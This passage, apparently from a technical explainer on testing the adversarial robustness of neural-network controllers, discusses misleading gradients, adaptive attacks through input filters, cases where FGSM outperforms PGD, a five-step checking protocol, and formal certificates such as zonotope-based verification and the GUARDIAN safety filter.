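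The evidence is weaker for a second type of controller, the Action Chunking Transformer. The 200-step attack reduced its success to zero with either the average or the median. The study then cut the attack to 20 steps, and the median raised success from 1% to 59.5%, but this attack was already known to be too short. Keeping 200 steps and lowering ε would have shown whether the median helps against smaller perturbations that the attacker has fully optimised.

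### Gradients that mislead the attack

More attack steps don't help if the gradients don't point in a useful direction. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes: operations such as rounding that have no useful gradient, random defences that give a different gradient each time, and very long computations that can make gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large.

Limited numerical precision can accidentally have the same effect, for example when softmax probabilities round to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in networks trained on voting data because the networks had become almost completely confident. For another network, attack success did not rise steadily with the budget. A modified loss overcame the problem.

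*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* gives a clear recent example. It compares image classifiers with the same architecture, trained by either supervised learning or reinforcement learning. The table shows their accuracy under several attacks. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and Square Attack is a random search that uses no gradients. The attacks have different settings, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

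| Attack | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 250 steps | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| Auto-PGD | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| PGD computed on the supervised network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The second network's large advantage under PGD almost disappears under the other attacks. PGD took 250 steps, which together could cover more than ten times its budget, so it did not fail for lack of steps or reach. Successive gradients on that network tended to point in slightly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2, compared with 0.8 for the supervised network. A tester who only added steps could easily have missed this. These networks are classifiers, but many controllers also learn from policy gradients and could have the same weakness.

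### Attacks that leave out the defence

Some tests compute perturbations on the undefended controller and apply them to the defended one. This gives the defended controller an unfair advantage, because the attacker optimised the perturbations for a different network. Retraining without the defence, using a new random seed, might reduce the harm almost as much. A tester can check this by applying the same perturbations to a second undefended controller, trained separately. If that controller also does well, little of the improvement is due to the defence.

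Transferred perturbations are still useful as an extra test. In the last row of the table, they harmed the reinforcement-learning network far more than PGD did using that network's own gradients.

A similar problem affects filters applied to the readings before they reach the controller. In the benchmark from Mohan and colleagues, the attack code receives the observation and the controller but not the filter. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025), which places small trained filters in front of an image classifier as a defence, calls this kind of test non-adaptive and reports adaptive tests separately. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes non-adaptive tests as necessary but of very little value as evidence.

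An adaptive attack treats the filter $g$ and the controller $f$ as one function, $f(g(o))$. If $g$ has no useful gradient but changes the readings only slightly, the attacker can use an approximation that Athalye and colleagues introduced:

$$\nabla_o L\bigl(f(g(o))\bigr) \approx \nabla_x L\bigl(f(x)\bigr)\Big|_{x=g(o)}$$

The attacker runs the real filter to get $x = g(o)$, then computes the gradient as if the filter had left the readings unchanged. Skipping the filter in the first step too makes the attack much weaker, and made it useless against one defence. If the filter is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Guesmi and Shafique explain that this breaks most random filters because the gradients through different draws are still largely similar. They trained *DRIFT*'s filters to make those gradients differ.

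The filters in the controller benchmark need different attacks:

- **Rounding to 16 levels.** If the levels are 0.133 apart, a change of 0.05 in a chosen direction can push about 38% of readings past a rounding threshold. Each of those readings then moves by 0.133, which is 2.7 times the attacker's budget.
- **Averaging the last three readings.** A steady error survives averaging, so an adaptive attacker would keep pushing in the same direction.
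- **Taking the median of the last five readings.** The newest reading is often not the median, and its gradient at that step is then zero. It can still affect later medians, so the attacker has to plan across several steps.

The averaging filter may really help the SAC lander under PGD, but confirming this would require an attack that includes the filter.

### When FGSM does more harm than PGD

For classifiers, a single-step attack that beats an iterated one is a standard warning sign. PGD can search everywhere FGSM can, so it should find a loss at least as high. If it doesn't, its search has probably got stuck or has a bug. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke a defence called Sabre by fixing one line of code. The paper that introduced Sabre had explained why iterated attacks did not have to do better than single-step ones in its tests.

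The order is less conclusive for controllers, because PGD maximises a loss at one observation while the tester measures performance over an episode. In the benchmark from Mohan and colleagues, lower scores mean more harm:

| Undefended controller | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, lander | 0.793 | 0.848 |
| DQN, highway | 0.969 | 0.989 |
| SAC, lander | 0.967 | 0.590 |
| SAC, highway | 1.002 | 1.004 |

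FGSM did more harm to both DQN controllers. The difference for the DQN lander is about twice the rough standard error estimated earlier, while the highway difference is small enough to be due to chance. The order clearly reverses for the SAC lander. But the benchmark limits perturbations by ℓ∞ norm for discrete actions and by ℓ2 norm for continuous ones, so the DQN and SAC results are not directly comparable.

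The apparent reversal is much larger in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*. The undefended controller's success rate fell to 2.5% in the worst of 21 settings but was 72.5% under PGD with five restarts at ε = 0.20. The paper attributes the 2.5% to FGSM at the same budget in its introduction but doesn't name the attack in its main results table. In an illustrated episode, only one of four robots reached its goal under FGSM at 0.20, which gives the attribution some support. It is plausible but worth checking against the raw results, because the worst setting could in principle be one of the noise tests.

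There are at least four possible explanations for such a reversal, and all of them can be tested.

PGD with ten steps of ε/10 may not use the full budget, which could explain the DQN results. This is unlikely to explain the results of the path-finding study, where the steps are twice as large. Increasing the step size and the number of steps while keeping ε fixed would test this explanation.

FGSM changes every reading by the full budget ε, while PGD can change some readings by less. To test whether this matters, a tester can extend each change in PGD's final perturbation to ε in the same direction and rerun the episodes. If the harm rises to FGSM's level, the size of the changes explains why PGD did less harm.

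PGD may move the controller further from its preferred action than FGSM does, but towards a fairly harmless alternative. To check, the tester runs both attacks on the same saved observations and compares the losses. If PGD's loss is lower, its search is failing. If PGD's loss is higher but it reduces the return less over whole episodes, the loss is a poor guide to harm. Tramèr and colleagues found the same fault in many tests of classifiers, where even the input with the highest possible loss might not have caused an error.

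Repetition might explain a very large gap between FGSM and PGD. The path-finding controller has no memory and always takes its top-scoring action. If FGSM makes a robot wait and nothing around it moves, the robot gets the same map and the same perturbation at the next step, so it waits again. It could stay stuck for the rest of the episode. PGD picks a new random start at each step, which may free the robot. If that happens at just 10% of steps, the chance of staying stuck for 20 steps is 12%. Reusing one random start for PGD throughout the episode would test this explanation.

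Whatever the cause, FGSM's perturbations were also available to PGD. If the 2.5% score does come from FGSM, the undefended controller's worst case at ε = 0.20 is no better than 2.5%, and PGD's 72.5% is far too optimistic. The defended controllers' scores of 79.2% and 82.5% under the same PGD attack may also be too optimistic.

The defence may still have worked. The first recipe, Adv-PPO, kept at least 59.2% success in all 21 settings, so its advantage under FGSM at 0.20 would be at least 57 percentage points. But FGSM was used both to train it and to select its final version. Training against one attack can distort the gradients that the attack relies on without making the controller more robust. Testing with perturbations computed on a separately trained controller, or found without gradients, would help rule this out. The frozen copy that supplied the training attacks is a poor source for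 this test because the defended controller was trained on its perturbations.

### A protocol for checking the advantage

Five checks, in this order, catch most of these problems:

1. **Compare with noise of equal size.** Change each reading by ε in a random direction, with the same clipping as the attack. The gradient attack should do clearly more harm. If it doesn't, it may be broken, although some controllers really are about as sensitive to noise. On saved observations, also try many random perturbations. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests at least 10,000 per example. If they change actions that PGD could not, PGD's search is weak.
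2. **Sweep the steps and restarts.** Increase the step size, the number of steps and the number of random starts until the harm stops growing. Do this separately for each controller, since the defended one may need a longer search. Include FGSM's perturbation among the candidates. Choose the settings on one set of starting conditions and report results on another, to avoid exaggerating the harm.
3. **Attack through the defence.** Include every filter, source of randomness and stored reading in the attack. Then try perturbations from a substitute controller and a search without gradients.
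4. **Attack the return.** Use a critic or a learned attacker as well.
5. **Raise the budget until everything fails.** In the path-finding task, every map entry is 0 or 1, so a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker set them all to 0.5. Every map then looks the same, and a controller without memory always picks the same action. Only robots that can reach their goals by repeating one action should succeed. If PGD leaves many more successes at that budget, it is missing an attack that needs no gradients at all.

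Schott and colleagues note that some attacks make a task impossible for any controller, so a defended controller's collapse at very large budgets does not necessarily show a flaw in the defence.

When combining results from several attacks, the tester should take the worst result for each starting condition before averaging. If FGSM causes failure from only one of two starting conditions and PGD only from the other, each attack has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds from both.

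### What certificates add

However many attacks a controller survives, a worse one may exist. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed perturbation can push performance below some level. If $V_{\text{cert}}$ is that level, $W$ the true worst case and $J_{\text{attack}}$ the expected return under an attack, then

$$V_{\text{cert}} \le W \le J_{\text{attack}}$$

If the defended controller's certified return is higher than the undefended controller's return under some attack, the advantage is real for that model and budget, apart from sampling error in the attack result. A weak attack cannot create a false advantage here, because it only makes the undefended controller look better.

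Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train controllers to make such proofs easier. Instead of one perturbed observation, they pass the whole box of allowed observations through the network. They describe it as a zonotope, a shape with centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ of directions in which it extends:

$$\{\,c + G\beta : -1 \le \beta_i \le 1\,\}$$

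At the start, $c$ is the true observation and $G$ is ε times the identity matrix. A linear layer transforms both exactly. At a nonlinear layer, the method encloses the result in a slightly larger zonotope, so the final zonotope contains every action that an allowed perturbation could cause. Training then rewards good actions and penalises the size of the final zonotope.

For the four-number linear controller used earlier, this method gives a margin between 0.55 − 7.5ε and 0.55 + 7.5ε. FGSM reduces the margin to exactly the lower limit, so the attack and the proof give the same worst case. In a deeper network, the enclosures are wider than necessary, and the proven lower limit can be far below the margin the attack reaches.

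Certifying one action is not enough to certify an episode, because the effects of repeated errors can add up. In the control loop where the machine stays put without control and 90% of a deviation remains after each step, one false reading moves the machine by at most 0.1ε, but a steady error of ε eventually moves it by ε. A proof for the whole episode must cover every state the machine could reach at each step and every action the controller could take from those states.

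A proof that treats the machine's position and the controller's correction as unrelated quickly becomes too loose to be useful. It has to cover corrections in the wrong direction, so its bound on the deviation grows by 10% per step, plus 0.1ε. After 50 steps the bound is 116ε, while the true limit is just under ε. Zonotopes avoid much of this overestimate by tracking how the position and the correction are related.

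When actions are discrete and the physics is deterministic, the attacked episode is identical to the undisturbed one if no allowed perturbation can change any action along the undisturbed path. If a perturbation can change even one action, the machine may reach states that the certificates for that path do not cover.

Wendl and colleagues certified whole episodes on small tasks such as balancing a pendulum and flying a simplified quadrotor. They could verify their controllers for perturbations up to nine times larger than they could for controllers with standard training. Controllers trained against attacks outperformed standard ones under those attacks, but their certified performance was no better.

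The factor of nine measures how large a perturbation the proof can cover, not how large a perturbation the controller can tolerate. A proof may fail simply because the enclosures are too loose, so the results don't show that training against attacks had no benefit. Set-based training tightens the enclosures, which also makes verification faster. On a navigation task, one tool took 2 seconds to verify the set-trained controller and 423 seconds to verify the standard one, and two other tools could verify only the set-trained one.

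The version of the controllers that was easiest to certify at large budgets was also more cautious. Its quadrotor took longer to reach the goal, and it could do worse than a standard controller when perturbations were small or absent. The proofs need an accurate model of the machine, and current tools cannot handle the MuJoCo tasks common in research on controllers. On the hopper, Wendl and colleagues could only test their method with noise and attacks, rather than prove its robustness.

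A certificate can cover safety instead of return. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) protects a machine that uses a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. At each step, verification software computes every position consistent with the image and the attack budget. If the planned action could lead to an unrecoverable state from any of those positions, the system replaces it with a safer one. Under the paper's assumptions, a machine that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one.

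In a simulated taxiing test, a PGD attack with ε = 0.021 steered an unprotected aircraft off the runway, while the protected one stayed on it. The defence's calculation took about 0.03 seconds per step, within the 0.1 seconds available between actions. The proof covers only machines with a single control input and requires a known limit on the network's ordinary estimation error. Calculating the recoverable states in advance also becomes exponentially harder as the number of state variables grows, so the method currently suits only machines with few state variables.
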